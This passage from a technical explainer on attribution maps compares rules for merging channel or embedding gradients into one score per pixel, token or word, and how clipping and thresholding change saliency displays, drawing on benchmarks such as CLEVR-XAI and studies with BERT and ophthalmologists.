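The rank metric gives a better comparison of the color assumptions. The largest absolute value scores highest, but only 0.01 above the L2 norm, possibly because the other rules combine weak noise from all three channels while it includes noise from only one. Cancellation between channels has a larger effect. For integrated gradients, taking the absolute value after the sum instead of before it lowers the score from 0.51 to 0.47.

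Setting negative totals to zero lowers the rank metric further, to 0.34, but slightly raises the mass accuracy. It removes brightness from both the object and the background, so the object's share of the total hardly changes. The rank metric still uses the K highest-ranked pixels, though, and object pixels with negative totals can no longer be among them.

LRP has identical scores for the last three rules because the version in this experiment passes on only positive contributions, so nothing cancels.

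### Choosing the best rule for each method

Osman and colleagues tested several rules because the literature had no agreed way to merge channels. An expanded version of the paper, *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, adds four rules that drop negative values first, for a total of ten. It covers eleven attribution methods and reports each one with the rule that worked best for it on each metric. This keeps a method from scoring low only because of an unsuitable rule, but it means the benchmark compares methods together with their rules.

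In the table above, when all methods use the same rule, LRP beats integrated gradients, and integrated gradients beat gradient times input. This holds for all six rules and both metrics. The order can change if the methods use different rules. Integrated gradients with the squared L2 norm score 0.68 on mass accuracy, while LRP with any of the other five rules scores at most 0.56. Someone who compares results from two papers without checking which rule each used could easily misjudge which method is better.

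Even when both methods use the same rule, the choice of rule can determine which method scores higher if the mask is less strict. Osman and colleagues also used a mask that covers every object in the scene, to check whether a map at least avoids the empty background. With this mask, integrated gradients has a mass accuracy of 0.97 under the squared L2 norm, compared with 0.90 for LRP. LRP scores higher under each of the other five rules, for instance 0.84 to 0.78 under the largest absolute value. Both methods score highest under the squared L2 norm, so reporting only each method's best score would rank integrated gradients above LRP.

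The expanded benchmark adds 100,000 complex questions that involve relations between objects. One is about the material of a large purple cube behind a brown shiny cylinder. Several objects can be relevant to such a question, so the benchmark has several masks. The narrowest marks only the objects the question singles out, two on average, and the broadest marks everything. Osman and colleagues tuned the rules on the simple questions and kept them for the complex ones, which makes the complex questions a partly independent check. The order of the methods stayed largely the same.

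The table shows seven of the eleven methods. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that blocks negative signals on the way back through the network.

| Method | Complex questions, singled-out objects: mass | Same: rank | Simple questions, all objects: mass | Same: rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LRP | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
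| Guided Backpropagation | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| Gradient | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Gradient times input | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

Tuning led to similar rules for almost every method. For rank accuracy, every method with several channels used the largest absolute value. For mass accuracy, most used the squared L2 norm, and integrated gradients used it after dropping negative values.

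Unlike the other methods' maps, Grad-CAM's maps were not squared, because they have only one channel and needed no merging. In the last two columns, Grad-CAM beats SmoothGrad and the gradient on rank accuracy but has less than half their mass accuracy. The breadth of its maps may explain some of the gap in mass accuracy, but the other methods also benefited from squaring, which raises contrast.

The plain gradient's best setting for mass accuracy squares the gradient first and then applies the squared L2 norm, so each pixel's value is the sum of the fourth powers of its channel gradients. For the four invented pixels, this would give 512, 48, 625 and 3. Pixel C would overtake A, and the mass accuracy for an object made of A and C would rise to 0.96. In the expanded version, gradient times input also uses a squared gradient, and its mass accuracy on the all-objects mask rose from 0.43 to 0.56.

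A map can therefore have high mass accuracy either because it highlights the right pixels or because it darkens everything except its few strongest pixels. The second kind of map may even be useful to a reader who sees only the picture. Rank accuracy is more reliable evidence about an attribution method here, because squaring the final values cannot improve it.

### Aggregation as a separate stage

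In benchmarks like this one, researchers vary the rule for combining channels while keeping the attribution method fixed. *There and Back Again* presents a framework in which many known methods differ only in what they extract from the network and how they aggregate it.

A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every location, so the gradient for those weights is a sum with one term per location. During extraction, the framework keeps these terms separate. Each term measures how much one location would contribute to the change in the layer's weights during a training step.

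This idea works anywhere in a network if we add an imaginary layer that leaves its input unchanged. If the layer adds 0 to every channel, each location's term is its gradients, g. If it multiplies every channel by 1, the term is each gradient times the corresponding value, g × x. In both cases, each location has one number per channel, and aggregation reduces these to a single number.

| Extracted at each location | Aggregation | Result |
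| --- | --- | --- |
| g | Largest absolute value | The gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues |
| g × x | Signed sum | Gradient times input, summed over channels |
| g × x | Drop negative values, then L2 norm | Selective NormGrad, a new method |
| Every gradient times every value | L2 norm of all the products | NormGrad, a new method |

The last row comes from imagining a convolutional layer in which every channel can influence every other. The list then becomes a grid that multiplies each channel of g by each channel of x, and the grid's norm equals the L2 norm of g times the L2 norm of x.

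Separating the two stages lets us change one and keep the other. *There and Back Again* does this for the plain gradient in the Pointing Game, which counts how often a map's brightest point falls on the object or within 15 pixels of it. In the difficult photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set, the object fills less than a quarter of the image and at least one other kind of object is present.

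| Network and images | Largest absolute value | Signed sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50, all images | 83.9% | 80.0% |
| ResNet50, difficult images | 70.3% | 62.9% |
| VGG16, all images | 86.6% | 76.8% |
| VGG16, difficult images | 66.4% | 57.9% |

Taking the largest absolute value scored highest every time, by 4 to 10 percentage points. For comparison, always pointing at the center of the image scores 69.6% on all images and 42.4% on the difficult ones. Each version was scored at the layer where it worked best, and the channels of an inner layer are learned features instead of colors, so the result is only indirect evidence about red, green and blue.

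The signed sum did much better with g × x, reaching 90.2% on all images and 81.9% on the difficult ones with ResNet50. This makes sense because the products are estimated contributions to the score, so they can be added. Summing raw gradients assumes that every channel rises by the same amount, which is an odd assumption for hundreds of unrelated features.

The signed sum also gives opposite maps to two classes with exactly opposite gradients, whereas taking absolute values makes their maps identical. The Pointing Game doesn't measure this advantage.

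### Inputs with more than three channels

A network that processes satellite images may receive many wavelengths, including infrared, as separate channels. The choice of rule for combining channels then matters more, because the L1 norm can be as large as the number of channels times the largest absolute value.

Suppose one pixel has a gradient of 1 in every channel and another has a gradient of 5 in one channel and 0 in the others. With three channels, the second pixel is brighter under the L1 norm (5 versus 3), the L2 norm (5 versus 1.7) and the largest absolute value (5 versus 1). With thirteen channels, the first pixel is brighter under the L1 norm (13 versus 5), but the second is still brighter under the other two.

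Ma, Yang and Townsend (2026), in *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation*, argue against merging the channels at all for such data. A heatmap shows where the evidence is, and a ranking of wavelengths shows which ones matter overall, but the two together don't show which wavelength matters where. For example, take a bird with a red belly and a blue head:

| | Red channel | Blue channel | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
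| Belly | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Head | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The heatmap would show the belly and the head as equally important, and the ranking would do the same for red and blue. Rebuilding the table from these sums alone, by multiplying each region's sum by each color's sum and dividing by the total, would give 3 × 3 / 6 = 1.5 in every cell. The sums would be the same if the belly were blue and the head red.

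Their method divides the image into a grid and scores each channel in each cell separately. For each cell, it leaves the rest of the image unchanged, replaces different combinations of the cell's channels with neutral values, and averages how much each channel adds to the class score. These averages are Shapley values, a standard way in game theory to divide a result among the participants. Their signed sum within a cell equals the change in the class score from replacing the whole cell, although positive and negative values can still cancel in that sum.

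Ma and colleagues tested this on bird photographs, thirteen-channel satellite images of land use and six-channel images of burned areas. In tests that remove or restore parts of the image, their method outperformed integrated gradients, several other methods, and a heatmap multiplied by one fixed set of channel weights. Its lead over the fixed weights was modest in the restoring test on birds, 0.713 to 0.689. When the test removed single channels from single cells, the method had a larger lead on the satellite images than on the birds. These tests somewhat favor the method because it also computes its scores by replacing parts of the image. Still, the results suggest that merging channels loses more when they carry distinct physical information.

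Scores can be hard to use even when the channels are kept separate, because neighboring wavelengths often carry overlapping information. *Illusion of Explainability* (Tahiliani, 2026) studied a classifier that identifies crops from satellite images taken over time. Three attribution methods gave high scores to wavelengths known to be sensitive to vegetation, and removing the top-ranked wavelengths from the trained model's input reduced its performance more than removing random ones. But retraining the model on wavelengths selected by these rankings did not reliably improve it.

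Tahiliani attributes this to redundancy. In all 252 possible sets of five wavelengths, the data varied in only about 1.4 to 2.6 effectively independent ways, so a new model could find the same signal in other channels. A high score for one channel shows that the trained model uses it, but other channels may carry the same information.

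## How do hundreds of embedding dimensions become one score per token?

A token's embedding has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, far more than even a 13-channel pixel. The base version of BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often adapt to classify text, uses 768, so the aggregation rule must reduce each token's 768 signed gradients to one score.

### The rules in use

Write g for the gradient with respect to one token's embedding e, and d for the number of dimensions.

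| Rule | Formula | Can it be negative? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L2 norm | √(g₁² + … + g_d²) | No |
| L1 norm | \|g₁\| + … + \|g_d\| | No |
| Sum | g₁ + … + g_d | Yes |
| Mean | (g₁ + … + g_d) / d | Yes |
| Dot product with the embedding | g₁e₁ + … + g_d e_d | Yes |

The sum and the mean rank the tokens of a text identically, because the mean is the sum divided by d, which is the same for every token. The same is true of the L1 norm and the mean of the absolute values. The phrase "averages the gradient" in a paper could therefore refer to a signed score or an unsigned one.

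As with colors, the L2 norm of the gradient gives the largest effect that a small move of fixed length can have. The dot product of the gradient and the embedding, which is gradient times input summed over the dimensions, estimates how much the score would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero. Summing the gradient alone again gives the effect of raising every coordinate by the same amount, which brightens a pixel but has no obvious meaning for a token.

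### Embedding axes are not like colors

The 57th coordinate of an embedding has no fixed meaning, whereas a pixel's red value measures red light in every image and for every network. Suppose we take a trained model, apply the same rotation to all its token embeddings, and add a step that reverses the rotation before the first layer. The new model gives exactly the same output for every text, but its embeddings and gradients have different coordinates.

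For example, take a two-dimensional embedding (2, 1) with the gradient (1, −1). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 2.12) and (1.41, 0).

| Rule | Before rotation | After rotation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of the gradient | 0 | 1.41 |
| Mean of the gradient | 0 | 0.71 |
| L1 norm of the gradient | 2 | 1.41 |
| L2 norm of the gradient | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Dot product of gradient and embedding | 1 | 1 |
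| L2 norm of the element-wise products | 2.24 | 1 |

Rotating the embedding space doesn't change the gradient's L2 norm or its dot product with the input, because rotation preserves lengths and angles. The other rules, including the L2 norm of the elementwise product of gradient and input, depend on the choice of axes.

The rotation can also reverse the ranking of two tokens. Suppose a second token has the gradient (1.2, 0). Its L1 norm is 1.2, below the first token's 2. After the rotation, its gradient is (0.85, 0.85) and its L1 norm is 1.70, while the first token's norm falls to 1.41. The L1 norm would therefore rank the tokens in opposite orders for two models that behave identically on every text.

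This is probably a small problem for the L1 norm in practice. With 768 dimensions, the L1 norm can be from 1 to about 28 times the L2 norm, but if every token's gradient is spread over the axes in a similar way, the ratio is nearly constant and the two norms rank tokens the same way. The problem is more serious for the signed sum, which can be zero for a gradient of any length.

In BERT, the sum has the additional problem that it is always zero if the gradient is taken with respect to the embeddings before they are normalized. BERT adds position information to each token's embedding and then normalizes the result, which includes subtracting the average of the coordinates. Raising all coordinates by the same amount therefore has no effect on the output, so the gradient's entries add up to exactly zero for every token, and any nonzero sum is rounding error.

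The dot product is the most robust of the rules to a change of axes. Suppose we double the first coordinate of every embedding and halve it in the next step. The gradient (1, −1) becomes (0.5, −1), and its L2 norm falls to 1.12. The embedding becomes (4, 1), so the dot product is still 1. However, the dot product depends on where zero lies, as gradient times input did for black and mid-gray pixels.

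None of this proves that a rule finds the important words. It only shows which rules can give different answers for the same behavior.

### Mean against L2 norm

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) compared the mean with the L2 norm for three gradient-based methods. The study used three kinds of model: a convolutional network (CNN), BERT, and an LSTM, an older design that reads a text one token at a time. Each kind learned three tasks: classifying the sentiment of tweets, classifying film reviews, and deciding whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another (the e-SNLI dataset).

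People had marked the decisive words in all three datasets, such as "holds a stick" and "empty-handed" in a contradictory pair. One test measured how well each method ranked these words first, where 1 is a perfect score. Another masked tokens from the highest score to the lowest and measured the area under the model's performance curve, where lower is better. The table gives e-SNLI results averaged over five trained models.

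| Method and model | Human agreement: mean | Human agreement: L2 | Masking: mean | Masking: L2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient, BERT | 0.614 | 0.615 | 37.98 | 38.01 |
| Gradient, CNN | 0.600 | 0.600 | 34.26 | 34.16 |
| Gradient, LSTM | 0.502 | 0.502 | 38.29 | 38.26 |
| Gradient times input, BERT | 0.356 | 0.624 | 56.98 | 37.05 |
| Gradient times input, CNN | 0.435 | 0.580 | 47.06 | 31.55 |
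| Gradient times input, LSTM | 0.364 | 0.511 | 49.52 | 37.95 |
| Guided Backpropagation, BERT | 0.340 | 0.615 | 53.43 | 38.01 |
| Random scores | 0.297 | | 56.05 | |

Switching from the mean to the L2 norm took gradient times input from one of the worst methods to one of the best. The L2 norm did better than the mean on the masking test for all nine combinations of model and dataset, and it agreed better with the human markings in eight. But for BERT on film reviews, masking by the L2 norm was no better than masking at random.

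Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the mean did badly because averaging so many values smooths out their differences. This can't be the whole explanation, because the plain gradient has just as many values to average, yet the two rules did equally well on it. Cancellation between positive and negative entries seems a better explanation, but it fits the plain gradient result only if that gradient's entries had already lost their signs.

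The last BERT row supports this. Guided Backpropagation changes gradients only at ReLU activation functions, and BERT uses a different activation function, so on BERT the method should return the ordinary gradient. The two methods' results do match under the L2 norm, but under the mean one scores 0.340 and the other 0.614. Most likely, the "mean" for the plain gradient was a mean of absolute values. Captum, a widely used attribution library, returns absolute gradients by default from its saliency method, and averaging those gives the L1 norm divided by d.

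If so, the experiment compares signed scores with unsigned ones and shows little about averaging, because the mean of gradient times input is the dot product divided by d. The signed version's one advantage was that it predicted the CNN's confidence better than the L2 norm did. Confidence depends on how far the evidence favors one class over the others, and an unsigned score can't show which class a token favors.

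### Planted shortcuts

Human markings show what a person would look at, which may not be what the model uses. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) therefore created training data in which they knew which tokens determined the label. They copied some of the texts, inserted artificial tokens into the copies and set each copy's label by a simple rule. Under one rule, a single token determines the label. Under another, that token determines the label only if a second special token is also present. Under the last, the label depends on the order of two tokens.

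The trained models correctly labeled at least 99.7% of texts with planted tokens. Models trained only on the original data labeled 50% correctly, the level of guessing, so the successful models must have relied on the planted tokens.

The table shows the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted, for the single token, the token in context and the ordered pair, in that order. Only the highest-ranked token counts as top-ranked for the first rule, and the two highest count for the others. SST2 consists of short film-review sentences, IMDB of long film reviews, and Toxicity of Wikipedia comments.

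| Model and rule | SST2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, L2 norm | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
| BERT, mean | 0.41 / 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.41 / 0.45 / 0.44 |
| BERT, dot product | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
| LSTM, L2 norm | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.37 / 0.54 / 0.56 |
| LSTM, mean | 0.28 / 0.23 / 0.28 | 0.25 / 0.27 / 0.20 | 0.59 / 0.48 / 0.60 |
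| LSTM, dot product | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.35 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.68 / 0.88 |

The L1 norm did as well as the L2 norm for BERT and almost as well for the LSTM, where the largest gap was 0.08. This fits the expectation that the L1 norm's dependence on the axes matters little in practice.

BERT's results for the mean are oddly uniform, roughly as if the size of the mean still grew with the gradient but its sign were random. The planted token has the largest gradient, as the L2 results show, so a random sign would put it first about half the time and near the bottom otherwise. This fits the positions on Toxicity, where the single planted token ranked 48th on average under the mean and first under the norms. The zero sum in BERT may be the cause, since rounding errors tend to grow with the numbers being added and would produce this pattern.

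This confusion about means affected a 2021 search for planted tokens. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used the mean, citing Atanasova and colleagues, and found single planted tokens in SST2 only 12 to 13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute this low rate to the use of the mean.

For the LSTM, the dot product was usually the best rule, beating the L2 norm in seven of nine cases. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because shortcuts let signals bypass its layers, but they didn't test this. Each result comes from a single trained model. Atanasova and colleagues found the L2 norm better for their LSTM, although they first multiplied the gradients by the input, so the type of model alone doesn't determine which rule is best.

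### Signed and absolute scores under masking

Neither experiment shows whether the dot product failed on BERT because of its sign or because of the multiplication by the embedding. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) separates the two explanations by testing the same scores with and without their sign.

They used RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, and fine-tuned it on texts with 0 to 100% of the tokens masked, so that masked texts would be familiar to it. They then masked the 10% of tokens with the highest scores, recalculated the scores on the masked text, masked the next 10%, and so on. The result is the area between the model's performance curve under this masking and its curve under random masking. Higher is better, and a negative number means the scores picked out important tokens worse than random choice.

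| Score | SST2 | bAbI-2 (questions about simple generated stories) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient, L1 norm | 12.1 | 28.5 |
| Gradient times input, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Gradient times input, absolute | 7.1 | 27.3 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Masking one token at a time, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
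| Masking one token at a time, absolute | 16.6 | 28.5 |

These gradient-times-input scores represent each token as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the actual token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Each axis stands for a particular token, so rotating the embeddings can't affect even the L1 norm. Multiplying the gradient by this vector leaves only the actual token's entry, which equals the dot product of the token's embedding and the gradient with respect to that embedding. The signed score is this dot product, and the absolute score is its absolute value.

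On SST2, dropping the sign improved gradient times input from worse than random to moderately useful. Even without the sign, it was still worse than the gradient's norms, so multiplying by the input didn't help. With integrated gradients, however, keeping the sign more than doubled the result.

The sign of a token's score probably helps when it is correct. Masking one token at a time directly measures whether that token supports the label. Integrated gradients estimate this from gradients at many points along a path, while gradient times input uses the gradient at a single point. Ancona and colleagues' tests on images had already shown that the signs of such estimates can be unreliable.

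Signed scores also have an advantage in this test, as they did when Llorente and colleagues blackened pixels. Masking the supporting tokens first can push the model to the opposite label, so its performance can fall below chance. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the comparison unfair, but gradient times input had the same advantage and still performed worse.

### What studies of large language models use

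These experiments used models that are small by current standards, and researchers who work with larger ones have not settled on a rule.

| Study | Rule for the gradient | Rule for gradient times input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) | L1 norm or squared L2 norm | Dot product |
| *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) | L1 norm | L2 norm of the products |
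| *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) | L1 norm | |
| *GBC* (2026) | L1 norm | Product with the embedding |
| *ABLE* | | Dot product |

The sign has a clear use in *ABLE*, which scores every token of a multiple-choice question once for each answer option, so a token can count for one option and against another. The brain study, which uses attributions to predict brain activity, takes the L2 norm of the products, citing Atanasova and colleagues. This choice follows their results, but the score it produces depends on the axes of the embedding space.

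*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* comes closest to testing the choice, but it tried both norms for the gradient and reports only the better result, so readers can't tell how much the norm mattered. *GBC*, which uses gradients to measure how strongly one language-model agent's output influences another's, defines four scores by combining each of its two rules with either the mean or the maximum over tokens. No one appears to have repeated the controlled comparisons on a current large language model, so the evidence that the L2 norm works better than signed scores comes from BERT-sized models from 2020 to 2023.

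### From pieces of words to whole words

One score per token may not mean one score per word, because language models split many words into several tokens. For example, a model might split "unwatchable" into three tokens with scores of +2, −3 and +1, but keep "dull" as a single token with a score of +2.5.

| Rule | "unwatchable" | "dull" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of signed scores | 0 | +2.5 |
| Mean of signed scores | 0 | +2.5 |
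| Sum of absolute scores | 6 | 2.5 |
| Mean of absolute scores | 2 | 2.5 |
| Highest signed score | +2 | +2.5 |
| Signed score with the largest magnitude | −3 | +2.5 |

The split word has no net effect under the signed sum but more than twice the importance of "dull" under the absolute sum.

For scores that estimate contributions, such as dot products and integrated gradients, the signed sum is the natural choice because it preserves the total, as it does with color channels. If a word is split into three pieces, taking the mean of their scores would divide the word's contribution by three.

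Summing the norms of a word's pieces favors words that the tokenizer splits more finely, such as rare words and names, because each additional piece adds a positive amount. With the L1 norm, the sum equals the norm of all the pieces' gradients joined into one long vector. With the L2 norm, the sum is usually larger than the joint norm. For example, two pieces with norms of 3 and 4 sum to 7, but their joint norm is 5. Summing also favors longer passages. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* scores each source in a prompt by summing the L1 norms of its tokens' gradients, so a long source can outscore a short one even if its individual tokens matter less.

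Averaging removes this advantage. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) uses the mean to decide which words to alter when testing a model, and leaves out punctuation tokens so they don't affect a word's score. The *Saliency* documentation for Interpreto, a tool for explaining language models, also lists the mean as the default, with the sum, maximum, minimum and signed maximum as alternatives.

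Averaging the scores of a word's pieces only partly removes the effect of how the tokenizer splits the word, though the robustness study argues that it makes the word's importance independent of the split. If a word is split into three pieces with scores of 6, 0 and 0, the mean is 2, and the word ranks below an unsplit word with a score of 3. The maximum would keep the 6, but it would give the same score to a word whose three pieces all score 6.

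## Why are the largest values clipped, and what does the cut-off change?

Once every pixel has a single score, the scores are converted to shades of gray. Making zero black, the largest score white and everything else a proportional gray often fails with gradients, because a few pixels have far larger values than the rest. Smilkov and colleagues warned in 2017 that these outliers can leave a map almost entirely black. They capped values at the 99th percentile, which makes the strongest 1% of pixels white and leaves the range of grays for the rest. They chose this cut-off by looking at the maps and found it sufficient.

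### The fireboat

Sundararajan and colleagues measured the problem in 2019 on a photograph of a fireboat spraying water. They computed integrated gradients for the "fireboat" score of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, then kept the positive pixel scores and scaled them so that the largest had a brightness of 255. The resulting picture showed the water jets on the left of the photograph but not the boat or the jets on the right. It looked much like a picture of only the 500 highest-scoring pixels, which hold just 7.7% of the map's total.

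The fireboat isn't unusual. Across 63 images and three attribution methods, showing 80% of the total would take about 150,000 of a million pixels. The scores have a large range, so most pixels look dark next to the strongest ones. They also have a long tail, so the dark pixels, though individually weak, together hold most of the total. Because of this tail, a nearly black map is not a fair summary of the scores.

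To see what clipping does, start with the strongest pixel and keep adding the next strongest until the sum reaches 75% of the total. In the fireboat map, the strongest pixel has about 25 times the score of the last one added. If the strongest has a brightness of 255, the last has 255 / 25 ≈ 10, which looks black. Clipping at the 99th percentile lowers the ratio to about 5, so the last pixel's brightness rises to 255 / 5 ≈ 50, a visible dark gray. These two ratios imply that the strongest pixel was about five times the cut-off:

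| Pixel | Relative score | Brightness, unclipped | Brightness, clipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The strongest | 25 | 255 | 255 |
| One exactly at the 99th percentile | 5 | 51 | 255 |
| The one that completes 75% of the total | 1 | 10 | 51 |

Clipping hides differences among the highest scores. A pixel at the cut-off looks the same as one with five times its score, and in an image of a million pixels, about 10,000 are equally white. Sundararajan and colleagues accept this because it affects only 1% of the pixels. However, a reader may particularly want to compare those pixels, for instance to find out whether the water jets matter more than the boat.

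Clipping is the simplest way to reduce the range, but not the only one. Taking the square root of every score would also turn a ratio of 25 into one of 5, and it would keep the strongest pixels distinct. But throughout the map, a pixel with twice the score of another would be only about 1.4 times as bright. Clipping preserves the proportions between scores below the cut-off, but makes all pixels above it equally bright.

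### Clipping and thresholding

This invented map of 1,000 pixels has a similar long tail. Its 99th percentile is 30 and its 95th percentile is 6.

| Number of pixels | Value of each | Share of total | Brightness, unclipped | Clipped at 30 | Clipped at 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 100 | 20% | 255 | 255 | 255 |
| 16 | 30 | 24% | 77 | 255 | 255 |
| 80 | 6 | 24% | 15 | 51 | 255 |
| 200 | 2.5 | 25% | 6 | 21 | 106 |
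| 700 | 0.2 | 7% | 1 | 2 | 9 |

Without clipping, 980 of the 1,000 pixels are almost black, although they account for 56% of the total. Clipping at the 99th percentile makes the group of 80 visible. Clipping at the 95th also brings out the 200 weaker pixels, but it makes a value of 6 look the same as a value of 100.

Thresholding instead changes the low values, setting every value below a cut-off to zero. People usually give both cut-offs as percentiles, so "the 99th percentile" in a caption can refer to either operation, even though the resulting pictures are nearly opposite. Clipping the invented map at its 99th percentile leaves all 1,000 pixels in place and turns the strongest 20 white, while thresholding it at the same value removes everything except those 20.

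Low values can also be clipped, which raises them to the cut-off instead of setting them to zero. If the color scale starts at that cut-off, these pixels are black either way.

### Share of pixels or share of the total

A percentile sets the cut-off by number of pixels. Two other rules are to keep the strongest pixels that together hold a chosen share of the map's total value, or to keep every pixel above a chosen fraction of the maximum. We can compare these rules on a second invented map, in which 500 pixels have a value of 3 and 500 have a value of 1. Its total is 2,000, the same as that of the long-tailed map.

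| Pixels to keep | Long-tailed map | Even map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The strongest 5% | 50 pixels, with 53% of the total | 50 pixels, with 7.5% of the total |
| The strongest that hold 80% of the total | 196 pixels | 600 pixels |
| Those above half the maximum | 4 pixels, with 20% of the total | 500 pixels, with 75% of the total |

With a percentile threshold, both pictures contain 50 bright pixels, so the reader can't tell that one map is concentrated and the other is nearly flat. A cut-off by share of the total makes the difference visible, but it is less convenient for someone who wants every picture to be equally sparse.

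A percentile also depends on how much of the image is empty. If half the pixels are background with scores of zero, the 99th percentile of the whole image is only the 98th percentile of the rest. If 80% are empty, it is the 95th. Cropping the background from a finished map can therefore raise the cut-off and darken a region whose scores haven't changed.

For a sentence, percentile clipping has little meaning. The strongest 1% of twelve tokens is less than one token.

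### What eye doctors preferred

Sundararajan and colleagues' test on diabetic eye disease directly addresses whether a clipped map is better for the reader, which the fireboat example doesn't show. Two ophthalmologists from a group of five, all board-certified, judged each photograph of a retina. They first graded the disease from the photograph alone, then saw two maps side by side, in random positions, and chose the one that better supported their evaluation. They could also give reasons, for example that one map missed important features or highlighted irrelevant ones.

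The first comparison used 87 images and compared an unclipped map with one that capped values at the 95th percentile and set those below the 30th to zero. The doctors preferred the unclipped map by about two to one. In most of the cases where they chose the clipped map, they did so because the unclipped map had missed important features, which it did more often. The clipped map more often highlighted features they considered irrelevant. Revealing more of the scores didn't help once a map showed the essential features.

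Sundararajan and colleagues conclude that their clipping was probably too aggressive and suggest giving readers a slider. That seems right, since clipping at the 95th percentile turns five times as many pixels white as clipping at the 99th, which Smilkov and colleagues recommend. The doctors rejected one strong setting, which also removed low values, and were not asked about a milder one.

The second comparison, on 51 images, was between the clipped map and outlines of its important regions. To draw the outlines, a program fills small holes in the map, removes isolated specks and joins the remaining pixels into connected regions. It then ranks these regions by total score and draws only the borders of the highest-ranking ones. The doctors preferred the outlines, again by about two to one, although the outlines missed more features than the clipped map. The doctors gave missed features as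 a reason in 31 of the 36 judgments against the outlines.

An outline discards much more than clipping does because it shows no differences in strength, but it leaves the photograph visible. A colored overlay hides some of the retina and works best over a gray version of the photograph, which removes color that a doctor might want to see. The study didn't compare outlines with unclipped maps, so it doesn't show which of the two the doctors would have chosen.

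The same five doctors made all the judgments, two per image, for a total of 174 in the first comparison and 102 in the second. The published error bars were calculated as if every judgment were independent, so they understate the uncertainty about what other ophthalmologists would prefer.

Preference is also an awkward measure of a saliency map. Sundararajan and colleagues used it because they had no ground truth, and they acknowledge that it would be better to test how accurately doctors diagnose with the maps. A doctor may prefer a map because it matches what the doctor already sees, even if the model relies on something else. In one photograph, the clipped map highlighted a notch unrelated to the disease. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that the model learned to use the notch as a clue because some makes of camera took a larger share of the pictures of diseased eyes. A doctor could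 reasonably call this highlight irrelevant, but it may be the most useful part of the map for a developer.

### Later studies of cut-offs

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, varied the cut-offs over a much wider range. They scaled Grad-CAM maps of photographs to values t between 0 and 1, then colored them using a lower cut-off p₀ and an upper cut-off p₁:

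- If t ≤ p₀, the pixel gets the darkest color.
- If p₀ < t ≤ p₁, its position on the color scale is (t − p₀) / (p₁ − p₀).
- If t > p₁, it gets the brightest color.

Here p₁ clips the largest values and p₀ acts much like a threshold, but both are fractions of the map's range, not percentiles. Each of the 90 participants completed 60 trials. In each trial, they saw nine versions of one map with different cut-offs and selected every version that faithfully captured a given object. A third of participants saw heatmaps, a third contour lines, and a third masks that showed only which pixels exceeded a cut-off.

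For heatmaps, the lower cut-off had the strongest influence on people's judgments. The upper cut-off mattered less, and people responded similarly to the full range from 0 to 1 and to narrower ranges with about the same midpoint. People accepted higher cut-offs, which shrink the visible area, when a map's bright area extended beyond the object, and favored lower ones when it covered only part of the object. Raising the lower cut-off can therefore make a map that spreads beyond the object look better targeted.

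People also accepted more versions of the map that covered too much than too little, on average 3.6 of the nine versions compared with 2.4. The ophthalmologists had almost the opposite preference, favoring a map that missed features over one with irrelevant highlights. But the tasks differ. Covering some grass around a dog hardly affects whether the map has found the dog, while a false mark on a retina could suggest a lesion.

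The display format mattered most when the map and the object overlapped well. As the overlap improved, the number of accepted versions rose almost twice as fast for heatmaps and contours as for masks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that viewers used the extra information in heatmaps and contours to discount dim regions. Viewers can't do this with a mask, because a pixel that barely exceeds the cut-off looks the same as the strongest one.

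These results don't transfer directly to gradient maps. Grad-CAM produces smooth, coarse maps without the scattered extreme pixels that make clipping necessary, so the upper cut-off could matter more for gradients than it did here. Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose maps that fit their objects imperfectly, and their participants had little or unknown experience with AI. Most importantly, the participants judged whether a map matched an object, not whether the model had used that object.

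### Color scales and overlays

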